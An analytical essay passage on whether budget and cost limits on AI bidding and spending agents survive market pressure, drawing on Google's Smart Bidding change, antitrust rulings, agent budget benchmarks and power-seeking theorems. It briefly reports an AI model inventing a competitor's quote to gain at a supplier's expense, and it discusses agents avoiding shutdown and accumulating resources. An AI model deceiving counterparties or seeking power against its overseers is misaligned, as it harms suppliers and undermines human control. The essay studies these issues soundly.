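Google's revenue could rise even if, as Google said, the change does not directly increase an advertiser's spending. The shop in the table pays $100 a day before and after the change, but it gives up ten cheap sales. If a rival with unspent budget buys them for $5 each, Google collects $150 a day instead of $100. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the effect on Google's total revenue.

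### Google's reasons and the critics'

Google says it made the change to make results predictable. Under the old system, the $5 cost per sale resulted from a small budget. A shop that saw 20 sales for $100 might double its budget and expect 40. But the software would raise its bids because it had more to spend, and if the cost per sale rose to $7, the shop would get only about 29. Search Engine Land's *Google explains what advertisers should expect from Smart Bidding changes* reports that Google wanted to reduce these swings by having the target control efficiency whatever the budget.

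This is a real benefit. The two hosts of the Smarter Ecommerce podcast, who measured the losses, concluded that Google's diagnosis was correct and that the change did what the company said it would, though much faster than they had expected from Google's description.

Critics objected that many advertisers had treated the target as a ceiling. Jarah Burke of Measured, which sells ad-measurement tools, warned that Google would now treat it as an instruction. PPC Land describes a July discussion in which several advertisers saw the change as a way to extract money from them. Burke's firm could benefit from advertisers' alarm, but the arithmetic in Google's own example supports the warning.

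The critics' best evidence is Google's advice to advertisers who cannot raise their budgets. In its FAQ, Google suggests that those who can accept a varying return use Maximize conversions, which has no cost target. Before August, an advertiser could enter a generous target and rely on a tight budget to get a better result. Now it has to keep the target accurate or drop it.

Google left the spending caps and stated targets unchanged but removed the gap between those limits and what was usually spent. This differs slightly from what a sceptic would predict, which is that whoever controls a limit will loosen it when that is profitable. An agent that may pay $10 per sale but usually pays $5 is more restrained than one that usually pays $10, and counting the campaigns with a $10 target would not reveal the difference.

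Google replaced the old behaviour in ten days, in software that advertisers use but do not own. No better bidder had driven it out of the market. The episode is therefore good evidence that an owner can remove a bidder's restraint, but not that competition erodes it.

### What US courts found about Google's power

In a competitive market, an advertiser that disliked the new bidder could advertise elsewhere. But two US courts have found that Google faces too little competition in important parts of the ad market.

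Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He also found that Google had charged more for those ads than a competitive market would have allowed. Google could do this without posting a higher price because it controlled the auction. One adjustment raised the runner-up's score, so the winner had to pay more to stay ahead, even if its own bid had not changed.

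The remedies in that case gave advertisers little new protection. Digiday notes that they did not include more detailed reporting on the searches that trigger ads or a return to bidding on exact phrases. Both sides have appealed. Google argues that it competed on merit, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government wants the appeals court to uphold the ruling and toughen the remedies. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

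The other case concerns ads on ordinary websites. Google owns AdWords (now Google Ads), the tool that bids for advertisers. It also owns DFP, the software that many publishers use to sell their ad space, and AdX, the exchange that connects the two sides. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publishers' software and for ad exchanges, but she did not find a monopoly in advertisers' buying tools.

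The buying tool still played a part in the offence. A Department of Justice document quotes the judge's finding that Google's employees understood that limiting access to AdWords advertisers compelled publishers to use AdX and DFP. Google could do this without raising any advertiser's budget or cost target. A bidder can therefore stay within every limit its user has set and still serve its owner's interests in ways the user never chose.

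The government asked the court to make Google sell AdX and DFP. Its lawyers argued that continued ownership would let Google manipulate the algorithms behind the system (So, 2026, *Google must rework digital advertising system, Virginia judge rules*). Brinkema refused on September 2, 2026, and instead ordered changes to how the auctions work (PPC Land, 2026, *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*). The European Commission, by contrast, holds that only a sale of part of the business would fix the problem posed by the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

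Some of the new rules apply directly to the bidder. The Department of Justice (2026) says that Google promised not to let AdWords bid in a discriminatory way and that the court prohibited bidding that favours Google's own services. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that AdWords may no longer steer bids toward AdX and DFP unless that follows from an advertiser's instructions about its return. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the government requested, and exempt DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. By late October, Google's appeal was already a point of dispute in a related publishers' lawsuit, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

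These findings weaken the premise that autobidders face strong competition. Advertisers compete hard for ad space, but a company with monopoly power over search text ads doesn't need to offer the best autobidder to keep its customers. Target CPA might have survived in a market with many rival suppliers, but its survival in Google search doesn't establish that.

### Misstating a goal to one's own bidder

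Ownership also affects what advertisers tell the software. A shop that can afford $10 per sale may now have to enter $5 to keep the results it had before August. The $5 is then the result the shop hopes to get rather than the most it is willing to pay.

An advertiser may have reason to misstate its goal even if it trusts the platform completely. Kolumbus and Nisan, who showed that a manufacturer can gain by lying to its own software, found a similar incentive in their 2022 paper *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*. The bidding programs in that paper learn from past auctions which bids would have earned the most profit.

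Suppose an ad space is worth $10 to shop A and $9 to shop B, and both shops enter these values truthfully into their bidding programs. In repeated second-price auctions, A's program learns to bid above $9 and wins. B's program can't win at a profit, and all its losing bids earn the same zero profit, so its bids stay scattered between zero and $9. If they average $5, A pays about $5 per ad space.

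Now B tells its program that the space is worth $12. The program learns to bid above $10, so A's program becomes the one that loses and scatters its bids. If those bids also average about $5, B pays about $5 for something worth $9 to it. Honest bidding is the best policy for a person who bids directly in a second-price auction, as the design intends, but B gains about $4 per ad space by lying to the learning software that bids for it. Kolumbus and Nisan found no such incentive in first-price auctions.

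Li and Tang reached a related conclusion about bidders with a required return. Even when an auction is truthful in each round, it may not reward an advertiser over a whole campaign for stating its true required return. They argue that part of the difficulty is that the advertiser can only adjust its stated goals and see what happens.

Advertisers also have reason to be cautious about revealing their true limits when the bidder's owner can read their targets. If a platform used those targets to set minimum prices, a shop that entered its true limit of $10 could end up paying almost $10 for every sale. Entering $7 would protect $3 of profit per sale, though the shop might lose some sales. The courts' findings don't show that Google uses targets this way, but an advertiser cannot easily check.

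An ambitious advertiser that distrusts its bidder may set a strict target, and an advertiser that has never thought about its target may have a generous one.

### Bidders from firms that do not run the auction

If limits last only because platforms choose to sell them, bidders from other firms should have fewer limits. We can check this on the open web, where competing buying tools can send their own bids to an exchange. The Trade Desk and Criteo, for example, sell bidding services without depending on a search engine of their own, and both let advertisers set goals for cost or return. This is some evidence against the idea that only a dominant platform would offer such goals.

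But the fact that a tool offers a goal is weak evidence of how many customers use it or how strictly the software keeps to it. A proper test, which nobody appears to have published, would compare similar advertisers who buy similar ad space through Google's tools and through independent ones. If both groups used cost targets about equally often, platform ownership could not be what sustains the targets. If advertisers mostly dropped their targets once they had a wider choice of bidder, the sceptic's explanation would be much more plausible.

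The August change suggests a sharper test. An independent firm could still let a campaign with a tight budget beat its target, and could advertise this as a reason to switch from Google. If independent firms did this and gained customers, it would look as though Google could make the change because its customers had few alternatives. If they instead raised their bids to the target, as Google did, Google's explanation about predictable results would become more convincing.

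But many independent firms charge a percentage of what the client spends, so they too earn more when budgets rise. A tool with a flat monthly fee, or a bidder that an advertiser built for itself, would make a cleaner comparison. Customers may also expect targets from every supplier because Google made targets familiar, in which case independent firms are less independent of Google than they look.

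Search is a poor place for the test because, even when outside software chooses the target, Google's bidder decides the individual bids, using data that no outsider has. Display advertising may become a better place over the next six years. The Department of Justice says Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system for real-time bidding, which should give bidders from other firms a fairer chance to compete.

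### When developer, user and marketplace are different parties

One company may develop a general AI agent, another may use it, and a third may own the market where it trades. In Andon Labs' test of fifteen real businesses, the models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Andon Labs provided the money and the rules, and Google sold the advertising. Google was both developer and seller whenever its own model, Gemini 4 Neon, bought Google ads. That doesn't mean Neon favoured them, but a developer in this position could train its model to overspend on the developer's ads, and the user might take a long time to notice.

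When the developer, user and marketplace are separate parties, each has some power over an agent's limits. The developer can change the behaviour of millions of agents with one update, much as Google did in August. The user can tighten or loosen the instructions, or switch to another developer, which is far easier than finding a substitute for Google search. The marketplace can refuse to deal with agents that break its rules.

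Competition between developers should favour the limits that users want for themselves. A business that gives an agent $1,000 to spend on stock has good reason to choose one that never exceeds that budget. If a developer quietly made its agents spend more, as a platform might if its customers couldn't easily leave, users could compare bills and switch to another developer.

The same competition gives much less support to limits that protect anyone other than the user. When Opus 5.5 invented a competitor's quote in the vending test, the business it was running gained at the supplier's expense. A user in that position may not want to switch to a more honest agent, and some users may look for a less honest one. We can learn little about this kind of limit from cost targets, because the advertiser who sets the target also pays when the bidder exceeds it. A ban on lying to suppliers would depend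 more on developers refusing to sell dishonest agents and marketplaces refusing to admit them.

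## How reliably limits are kept

Refusing to sell or admit agents that break their limits is practical only if some agents reliably keep them. Autobidders seem to. After Google's August change, the typical budget-limited campaign that Smarter Ecommerce tracked ended up close to its return target. But cost and return targets are easy to keep because they apply to an average over many small purchases.

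### Why an average is easy to keep

Suppose a shop spends a fixed amount on ads, and each sale happens independently of the others. If the shop expects N sales, the actual number will typically differ from N by about √N. Since the spending is fixed, the cost per sale is off by roughly the same proportion:

> relative error ≈ √N / N = 1/√N

A shop that spends $250 with a target of $10 per sale expects 25 sales. Its typical error is 20%, so the cost per sale could easily be $8.50 or $12. A shop that spends $25,000 with the same target expects 2,500 sales, and its typical error is 2%, or 20 cents, even if its software is no better.

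Averaging over many clicks evens out luck but doesn't correct a consistent error. If the software overestimates every click's chance of a sale by 10%, buying more clicks won't fix the estimate. The software has to compare its results with the target and lower its bids, which is easy when the next auction is seconds away and no single auction matters much.

Late results weaken this correction. Suppose the shop spends $300 a day, its true cost per sale rises from $10 to $20, and sales take a week to show up in its records. By then it has spent $2,100 and made 105 sales instead of 210. To average $10 per sale over a 30-day month, the software would have to get sales for about $8.70 each over the remaining 23 days. That may be possible, but only because most of the month's spending remains.

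Errors that affect many sales at once are harder to average away. A broken checkout page or a rival's discount lowers every click's chance of a sale together. If such a shared error is typically of relative size s, the formula becomes

> relative error ≈ √(1/N + s²)

| Expected sales | Independent errors only | With a shared error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 10% |

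The error never falls below 10%, however many sales the shop makes, unless the software detects the problem and responds. An agent that makes one large decision can't average out its errors over many smaller ones, and if the decision is irreversible, it can't correct a mistake afterwards either.

### Limits in code and limits in words

Google's billing system enforces an advertiser's monthly spending cap whatever the bidder does, but a general agent's limits are often just sentences in its instructions. *Agent Contracts* (2026) distinguishes soft enforcement, in which the agent sees in its instructions how much of its budget is left and has to restrain itself, from hard enforcement, in which a separate program tracks the agent's use and stops it at the limit.

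*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. Its agent repaired short Python programs on a budget of 1,532 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), enough for about two attempts. The agent worked on each of 136 programs four times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Average tokens used | Programs repaired |
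|---|---|---|
| No budget | 10,088 | 73.5% |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 9,281 | 76.5% |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 630 | 53.5% |
| Budget enforced and stated | 609 | 57.9% |
| Budget enforced, with an irrelevant sentence added | 602 | 60.7% |

Telling the agent its token budget without enforcing it reduced token use by only 8%, and the average run used six times its budget. In 121 of those 544 runs, the agent continued until it hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, 26 times the budget. When code enforced the budget, telling the agent about the budget helped no more than telling it that the task was part of a batch of evaluations.

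This is a hard test of whether instructions alone can keep an agent within a budget, because the agent had no running count of its tokens in the unenforced runs, whereas a shopping agent can add up prices. The agent tested was also a fairly small open model, and the leading models may follow a stated budget more closely.

Enforcement lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, but it also cut the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. With a million tokens and a long enough queue of similar programs, the capped agent would repair about 850 and the uncapped one about 73. A firm that pays for its tokens might well prefer the capped agent, unless leaving a program unrepaired costs it more than the tokens do.

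Limits in code have their own faults. *Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that hands work to a second agent also transfers part of its budget, so that the two can't spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $100 could in effect hand over minus $50 and end up with $150. That version also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both problems.

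Whether a limit holds also depends on when the program checks it. In *GateTruth* (2026), which tests AI agents on chip design, the program checks the budget between an agent's steps, so one long step can exceed the budget before the next check. Nobody knows exactly how many tokens a reply will use until the model finishes it, although *Concordat* limits each reply to the tokens that remain. Money is easier to control, since a shop normally quotes its price in advance and code can refuse a payment that would exceed the budget.

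But code can enforce a limit only if it can measure compliance. A payment system can block a $101 payment from a $100 account, but it cannot check whether an agent's email to a supplier is honest. Many limits on a general agent's conduct will therefore remain written instructions. Budgets are a convenient way to test how well agents follow such instructions, because breaches are easy to count.

### Early tests with budgets in the instructions

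In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's instructions included a budget and an order to reject any deal above it. The five budget levels ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost.

The share of negotiations that ended with a purchase over budget ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 2.73% for o3, the best negotiator of the nine models. These figures understate how often buyers overspent when the budget was below the retail price, because they include higher budgets, at which no buyer overspent. At the three budget levels below retail, o3's rate works out to about 4.6% of all negotiations, including those in which it bought nothing. All nine models are now obsolete, so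 the figures are mainly of historical interest.

A larger budget also made the buyers bargain less hard. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom, even though their instructions were always to get the lowest possible price. Some of that gap may exist because a buyer with little money can close a deal only at a large discount.

Agents can also confuse a ceiling with a target. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on shopping tasks. When the customer set a spending cap, 85% of the results respected it. When the customer asked to spend "around" a certain amount, only 49% fell within the intended range, often because the agent spent too little. The agents seem to have read the target as a ceiling. Google's advertisers had the reverse problem in August, when the software began to aim for a number that many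 of them had meant as a ceiling.

### Whether agents use a budget sensibly

An agent can stay under budget without considering it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) set a price for every action in a set of research tasks. For instance, a keyword search cost 18 units and a deep research tool cost 260. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, Anthropic's Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99% of the time.

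GPT-5.4 spent much less, but its behavior hardly changed with a larger budget. For 115 questions that required the deep research tool, the full route to an answer took about 322 units. With a budget of 202, GPT-5.4 never used the tool, which was reasonable because it couldn't complete the full route. With a budget of 644, it used the tool only three times. It spent little because it gave up or answered early. Gemini did respond to a larger budget, but by using the deep research tool on 19% of the questions that didn't need it, up from 1%.

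Agents are also poor at predicting how much of their budget a task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the model that produced it and asked at every turn how much more of the budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

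Agents that did better at the task were only slightly better at estimating the remaining cost, with a correlation of about 0.35 across the 20 combinations of model and task. In all 20, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it, and this bias did not average out over more turns. An autobidder corrects this kind of steady error by comparing its results with its target.

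The original runs had no budget constraint, so *BAGEN* measures forecasting more than keeping to a limit. Even these poor forecasts were useful. If a program had stopped each run as soon as the model predicted that it could not succeed, it would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### The newest models with real money

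The best models of late 2026 do much better. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models a digital currency worth real dollars to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the 80 payment tasks, and none of them overpaid or broke a budget. DeepSeek V4 Pro made such errors in 35% of tasks.

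The amounts were tiny, with budgets of a few cents in the published examples, and each model attempted each task once. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, the company whose gateway connected the models, so they have a commercial interest in agents that pay for things. Eighty tasks are also too few to rule out occasional errors. An agent that makes an error in 2% of tasks would still complete 80 tasks without an error about a fifth of the time (0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20).

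The errors were also correlated, so averaging gives little protection against an opponent who looks for a mistake that an agent makes every time. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times and Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times. A dishonest seller who discovered this could ask every Sonnet buyer to pay twice.

A budget cap would not have prevented the duplicate payment. In one published example, both models had 2.4 cents to spend. Sonnet spent 1.3 cents, including the duplicate payment, and Opus spent 2.2 cents because it refused to pay again and bought the missing data elsewhere. Sonnet stayed within its budget but wasted its client's money, and the payment system could not reverse the payment. A simple check of past receipts would have caught the mistake.

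### Training agents to keep a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, tried to train the agent itself to stay within a budget. They started with two small Qwen models that worked on everyday tasks in simulated apps. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model finished only 37% of its tasks within budget and the smaller one 19%. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model kept within it less than half the time, even though it could see its remaining budget after every step.

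Training that penalised exceeding the budget raised both the success rate within budget and the share of runs that stayed within budget. The better methods raised both substantially. The improvement carried over to budgets not used in training and to a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. When limited to ten steps, the trained models combined nearly two operations in each step, whereas a model trained on task success alone combined hardly any.

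How reliably the agent kept to its budget depended partly on the reward. One method gave the agent 1 point for success within the budget and 0 for anything else, so an agent that couldn't finish within the budget lost nothing by overspending. Another method also deducted a point whenever the agent went over budget. This generally produced the most reliable compliance, but the agent's success rate within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the simpler reward.

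Training with a hard cutoff at the budget worked less well than either, with an average gap of 7.6 points. If code always stops an agent at its budget, the agent never encounters the consequences of overspending. Lamb and colleagues point out that its perfect compliance in training is no evidence that it has learned to stop by itself. Likewise, years of bills below Google's spending caps are no evidence of how autobidders would behave without the caps.

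No method complied perfectly everywhere, and two aimed only to keep overspending to 5% of runs. Lamb and colleagues accept that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trained a coding model to limit how many questions it asked the user, and the tightest limits were the hardest to keep. With a limit of zero, the model never complied during 80 rounds of training. With an average limit of one question per four tasks, it exceeded the limit when tested.

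### The same failure rate at different stakes

An optimist can fairly say that agents learn to respect limits and that buyers can already choose models that have almost never broken them. How reassuring this is depends on the size of each decision.

Suppose an agent breaks its limit in 2% of purchases and pays double each time. If it makes 100,000 purchases of $5, about 2,000 breaches will cost its owner an extra $10,000. As long as the breaches are independent, the total will almost certainly be within $1,000 of that figure, so the owner can treat it as a 2% fee. If the agent instead makes a single purchase of $500,000, the expected loss is also $10,000, but the owner has a 2% chance of losing $500,000, which could mean bankruptcy. Over 35 purchases of that size, the chance of at least one breach is about even.

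Small purchases also give the owner time to react. After the first 1,000 purchases, the agent has wasted about $100 and left about 20 breaches in the records for the owner to find. With one large purchase, the owner sees no sign of trouble until the whole loss has occurred. Correlated errors remove much of this advantage, because an agent that pays every duplicate bill can lose a lot of money $5 at a time if nobody reads the receipts.

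On the other hand, large purchases are few enough for people to check. Spending an hour on a $500,000 purchase is worthwhile if it prevents an expected loss of $10,000, whereas checking 100,000 small purchases for a minute each would take almost 1,700 hours. *Concordat* includes a step for such checks, in which the model can request approval but only an approver outside the model can grant it. Advertisers already divide the work similarly when they set the budget themselves and leave individual bids to software.

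Approval is harder to arrange for decisions without a price, such as deleting customer records or promising a delivery date, because code can't easily identify the few that would do serious damage. Approval also takes time, which matters little to a firm that makes one large purchase a week. But where agents make many large decisions an hour, waiting for approval could be as much of a handicap as the board meetings in Critch's example.

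## What changes when an agent can keep what it earns

The amount of money an agent controls limits how much it can buy. An autobidder controls only the budget that the advertiser gives it, and it keeps none of its gains. Suppose a shop's autobidder spends $100 on ads that bring in 15 sales, each earning the shop $10 before advertising costs. The shop keeps the $150, and the next day the autobidder gets $100 again, as it would have if the ads had sold nothing.

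Economists usually explain market selection by *retained earnings*, the gains a firm keeps and can use to act on a larger scale later. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes two ways a market can remove a firm that keeps losing money. A firm that finances itself from retained earnings eventually runs out of them, and a firm that depends on outside investors loses their support. An autobidder has no earnings to retain, so only something like the second process can affect it.

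### When people move the money

Suppose a shop splits $200 a day evenly between two campaigns, each run by its own bidder. A sale costs $5 in the first and $8 in the second, so every week the shop moves $10 of the daily budget from the second to the first. After ten weeks the second campaign has stopped, and the first bidder's budget has doubled to $200 a day because its sales cost less, even though neither bidder kept any of its earnings.

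This kind of selection depends on the shop's judgement. The shop decides what counts as success, and it can move the money back. It will also stop adding money to a campaign once the extra sales are worth less than they cost. If the first campaign's next $100 would buy sales at $12 each, and a sale is worth $10 to the shop, the shop should leave the money where it is. A bidder that broke its cost target to win more sales might well lose budget.

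People don't always send money to the best performer, though. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, studied crypto projects that present themselves as AI investors. Many sell a tradable token whose price need not follow the agent's results. Some tokens had a total market value more than 10,000 times the money the agent managed. The 11 agent treasuries whose trades Yu and colleagues analysed still held over $30 million in paper gains, while the 925,323 people who had held the tokens lost a combined $191.7 million. Buyers seem to have rewarded a good story about AI. Advertisers are better placed because they can at least see what each sale cost.

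### Two agents with $100 each

An agent that keeps its gains doesn't have to wait for anybody to give it more money. Suppose that two agents start with $100 each and earn 10% in every period. The first has a cap of $100 and hands each period's $10 to its owner. The second reinvests everything. After n periods, the capped agent's share of the money that the two control is

> 1 / (1 + 1.1ⁿ)

| Periods | Capped agent | Reinvesting agent | Capped agent's share |
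|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| 8 | $100 | $214 | 32% |
| 16 | $100 | $459 | 18% |
| 24 | $100 | $985 | 9% |

The capped agent is as good at its job as the other one. It earned 10% every time and paid its owner $240 in total.

The most important assumption is that returns do not fall with size. In advertising they usually fall, because a bidder buys the cheapest sales first. If the second agent could earn 10% on only its first $200 and nothing on the rest, it would end with about $534, and the capped agent's share would be 16%. The example also leaves out losses and running costs, and it assumes that nobody stops the second agent.

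The cap holds back the agent much more than it holds back the owner, who can use the $10 to fund more capped agents. If the owner puts all the gains into new agents that also earn 10%, the owner will have $985 invested across nearly ten agents after 24 periods. Capped agents as a group will still control half the money. A cap on each agent can therefore last in a market where the capped agent falls behind, provided that ten agents with about $100 each can do what one agent with $985 can. They can't if the best opportunity costs $500 or if suppliers give large discounts for bulk orders.

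### Profit, luck and survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that markets select firms by their results, whatever their motives. A firm must make a profit to survive, but that profit can be far below the maximum. He pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, and their lucky choice may look like a wise one.

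On this account, a capped agent that covers its costs could survive indefinitely. But Alchian also gives a reason to be cautious about treating long survival as evidence. In an example he took from the mathematician Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing through luck alone. The strength of Target CPA's nineteen-year survival as evidence therefore depends partly on how many other bidding strategies the platforms tried and dropped.

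In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximise profits, since the assumption roughly summarises what a firm has to do to survive. According to Econlib, he still accepted that firms facing an uncertain future cannot deliberately maximise profits in advance.

Later models support Friedman only under restrictive conditions. Blume and Easley describe work by Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson in which prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. Firms that maximise profit then grow their retained earnings fastest and come to dominate. In a 2002 model, Blume and Easley let prices change as firms grew. Which firms were most profitable then depended on how much capital the others had. The market might never settle, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

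Their survey also covers a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner, who asked whether markets select firms that maximise expected profit, meaning the present value of the dividends that owners can expect. Such a firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The firms most likely to survive are more cautious. When agents can retain earnings, this favours those that pay their owners less than the owners would ideally want, which is a different problem from agents that want too much.

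### Saving, patience and accurate beliefs

Blume and Easley's own best-known results concern traders. Suppose that two traders bet against each other on a series of coin tosses. Each saves a fraction s of its money, spends the rest, and divides its savings between heads and tails in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. If q is the probability that a trader gave to the side that came up, each toss changes the ratio of their wealth like this:

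> new ratio = old ratio × (s₁ / s₂) × (q₁ / q₂)

A trader therefore gains on the other by saving more or by having more accurate beliefs, and higher saving can offset less accurate beliefs, and vice versa. Suppose the coin is fair. The first trader knows this and saves 97% of its money each time, while the second thinks heads comes up 60% of the time and saves 99%. Relative to the first, the second trader loses about 2% per toss from its mistaken belief and gains about 2% from saving more, so neither pulls ahead in the long run. If both saved 99%, the mistaken trader's share would shrink toward zero.

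The agent capped at $100 ends each period with $110 and saves only $100 of it, or 91%, while its rival saves everything.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general version for complete markets, where people can buy a contract that pays out in any future situation they choose. Survival in such a market depends only on beliefs and patience (how much weight a person gives the future relative to the present), not on attitudes to risk. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that the conditions they had found were necessary but not sufficient for survival.

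Real markets are incomplete, and the result can fail in incomplete markets. If optimists push up the price of an asset, a trader with accurate beliefs may sensibly choose to save less, and disappear from the market as a result. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a market that never comes to favour accurate beliefs, because new people keep entering and the process they are trying to learn about reveals its long-run average too slowly. A market for AI agents would also have many new arrivals, since developers keep releasing new models.

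This research suggests that one kind of limit puts bounded agents at a disadvantage. As in Christiano's savings example, an agent that stops reinvesting when it has "enough" will lose ground to an equally skilled agent that continues, if returns hold up. But the advantage comes from reinvesting, whatever the agent's reason for doing so.

### Why wanting the most money can lose it

Boundless ambition can even be a handicap. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet at even odds on something that happens 60% of the time. Every dollar it stakes earns 20 cents on average, so an agent that wants the highest expected wealth will stake everything it has, every time. Starting with $100, it faces these results after 25 bets:

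| Share of its money staked each time | Average result | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $267 | $165 |
| 60% | $1,700 | $12 |
| 100% | $9,540 | $0 |

The agent that stakes everything has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of having any money left. Its average is high only because in that one case it has over $3 billion. Staking 20% gives the fastest long-run growth here. Economists call choosing the stake this way the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that asset markets similarly select traders by the expected growth rate of their share of the wealth. Some rational traders' shares grow too slowly, and they lose their money to irrational traders.

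Staking everything ruins almost every agent, but when many agents do it, a few can get very rich first. Among a million such agents, about three would still have money after 25 bets, and each would have billions of dollars if anybody could afford to bet against them. They would probably go broke soon afterwards, but they could do a lot with the money before then.

### Keeping options open

Some researchers expect capable agents to seek money whatever their goals, because money is useful for almost anything. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical argument of this type. It studies agents that move between a limited number of states, receive a score in each one, and always follow the plan with the highest total or average score.

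Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a switch that turns it off for good, and the other leads to three rooms, where the agent can stay in any one of them. Each of these four outcomes has a different score. Of all the ways to assign the four scores to the outcomes, only a quarter give being switched off the highest score. In the other three quarters, an agent that maximises its long-run average score will avoid the switch. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice leads to a set of final outcomes that contains a copy of the set behind another choice, plus some more, then the choice with the larger set is better under most ways of assigning the scores.

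Power here means, roughly, the average score an agent could reach from where it is, across many possible goals. If scores are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent with only one possible outcome can expect 0.5, an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 0.67, and an agent that can choose the best of three can expect 0.75.

The proof holds only if the number of states is finite, the agent sees which state it is in and chooses perfectly, and the sets of options match in the way described. Trained AI systems rarely choose perfectly. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals. They conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

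Thorstad (2026) raises a further objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. If designers replaced the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states in which the agent could only count sheep, the theorem would imply that most agents would choose to go there and stay. If that is right, the problem is easy to fix, but if it is wrong because any sensible agent would see that these states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

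Thorstad's objection weakens the argument about shutdown more than the argument about money. The things an agent can buy with $985 but not with $100 differ in ways that matter to many goals. But he points out that something can be useful to an agent without the agent doing whatever it takes to get it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

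None of these three works discusses ad auctions, where a bidder has few options to preserve. It can save some budget for later in the day, and with $60 left at noon it can do everything it could do with $40, and more. But when the budget period ends, any money left over belongs to the advertiser. No bid can buy the software a second account, a larger budget or protection from an advertiser who wants to pause the campaign. So even a bidder that planned perfectly to keep as many options as possible would behave much like an ordinary one.

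### Agents with money of their own

Companies now offer ways for AI agents to hold money. *Wallet setup*, a documentation page from the blockchain network Base, explains how to give an agent a digital wallet so that it can pay for services and be paid for its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that the payments company Ant International has introduced a business account that agents can use under set permissions.

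The largest well-documented trial with real money is DX Terminal Pro, which ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that users put cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts and set a strategy for each. Only the agents could then choose ordinary trades. The profit from one trade could help pay for the next, whereas an autobidder's profit never directly pays for its later bids. The users still supplied the money. Barton and colleagues credit the agents' reliability largely to the software around the model, which checked each trade before it went through.

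The agents had money to reinvest but were not good at investing it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers the same trial and a second group of agents that traded from June to August. Of all positions, 43.2% moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but the agents closed almost half of those at a loss. A mechanical rule for when to sell would have added 0.39% per position. The researchers also tested several leading models on 416 recorded situations and could not tell the models apart by the quality of their decisions. If agents differ mainly in luck, the ones that grow will mostly be the lucky ones, as in Alchian's example.

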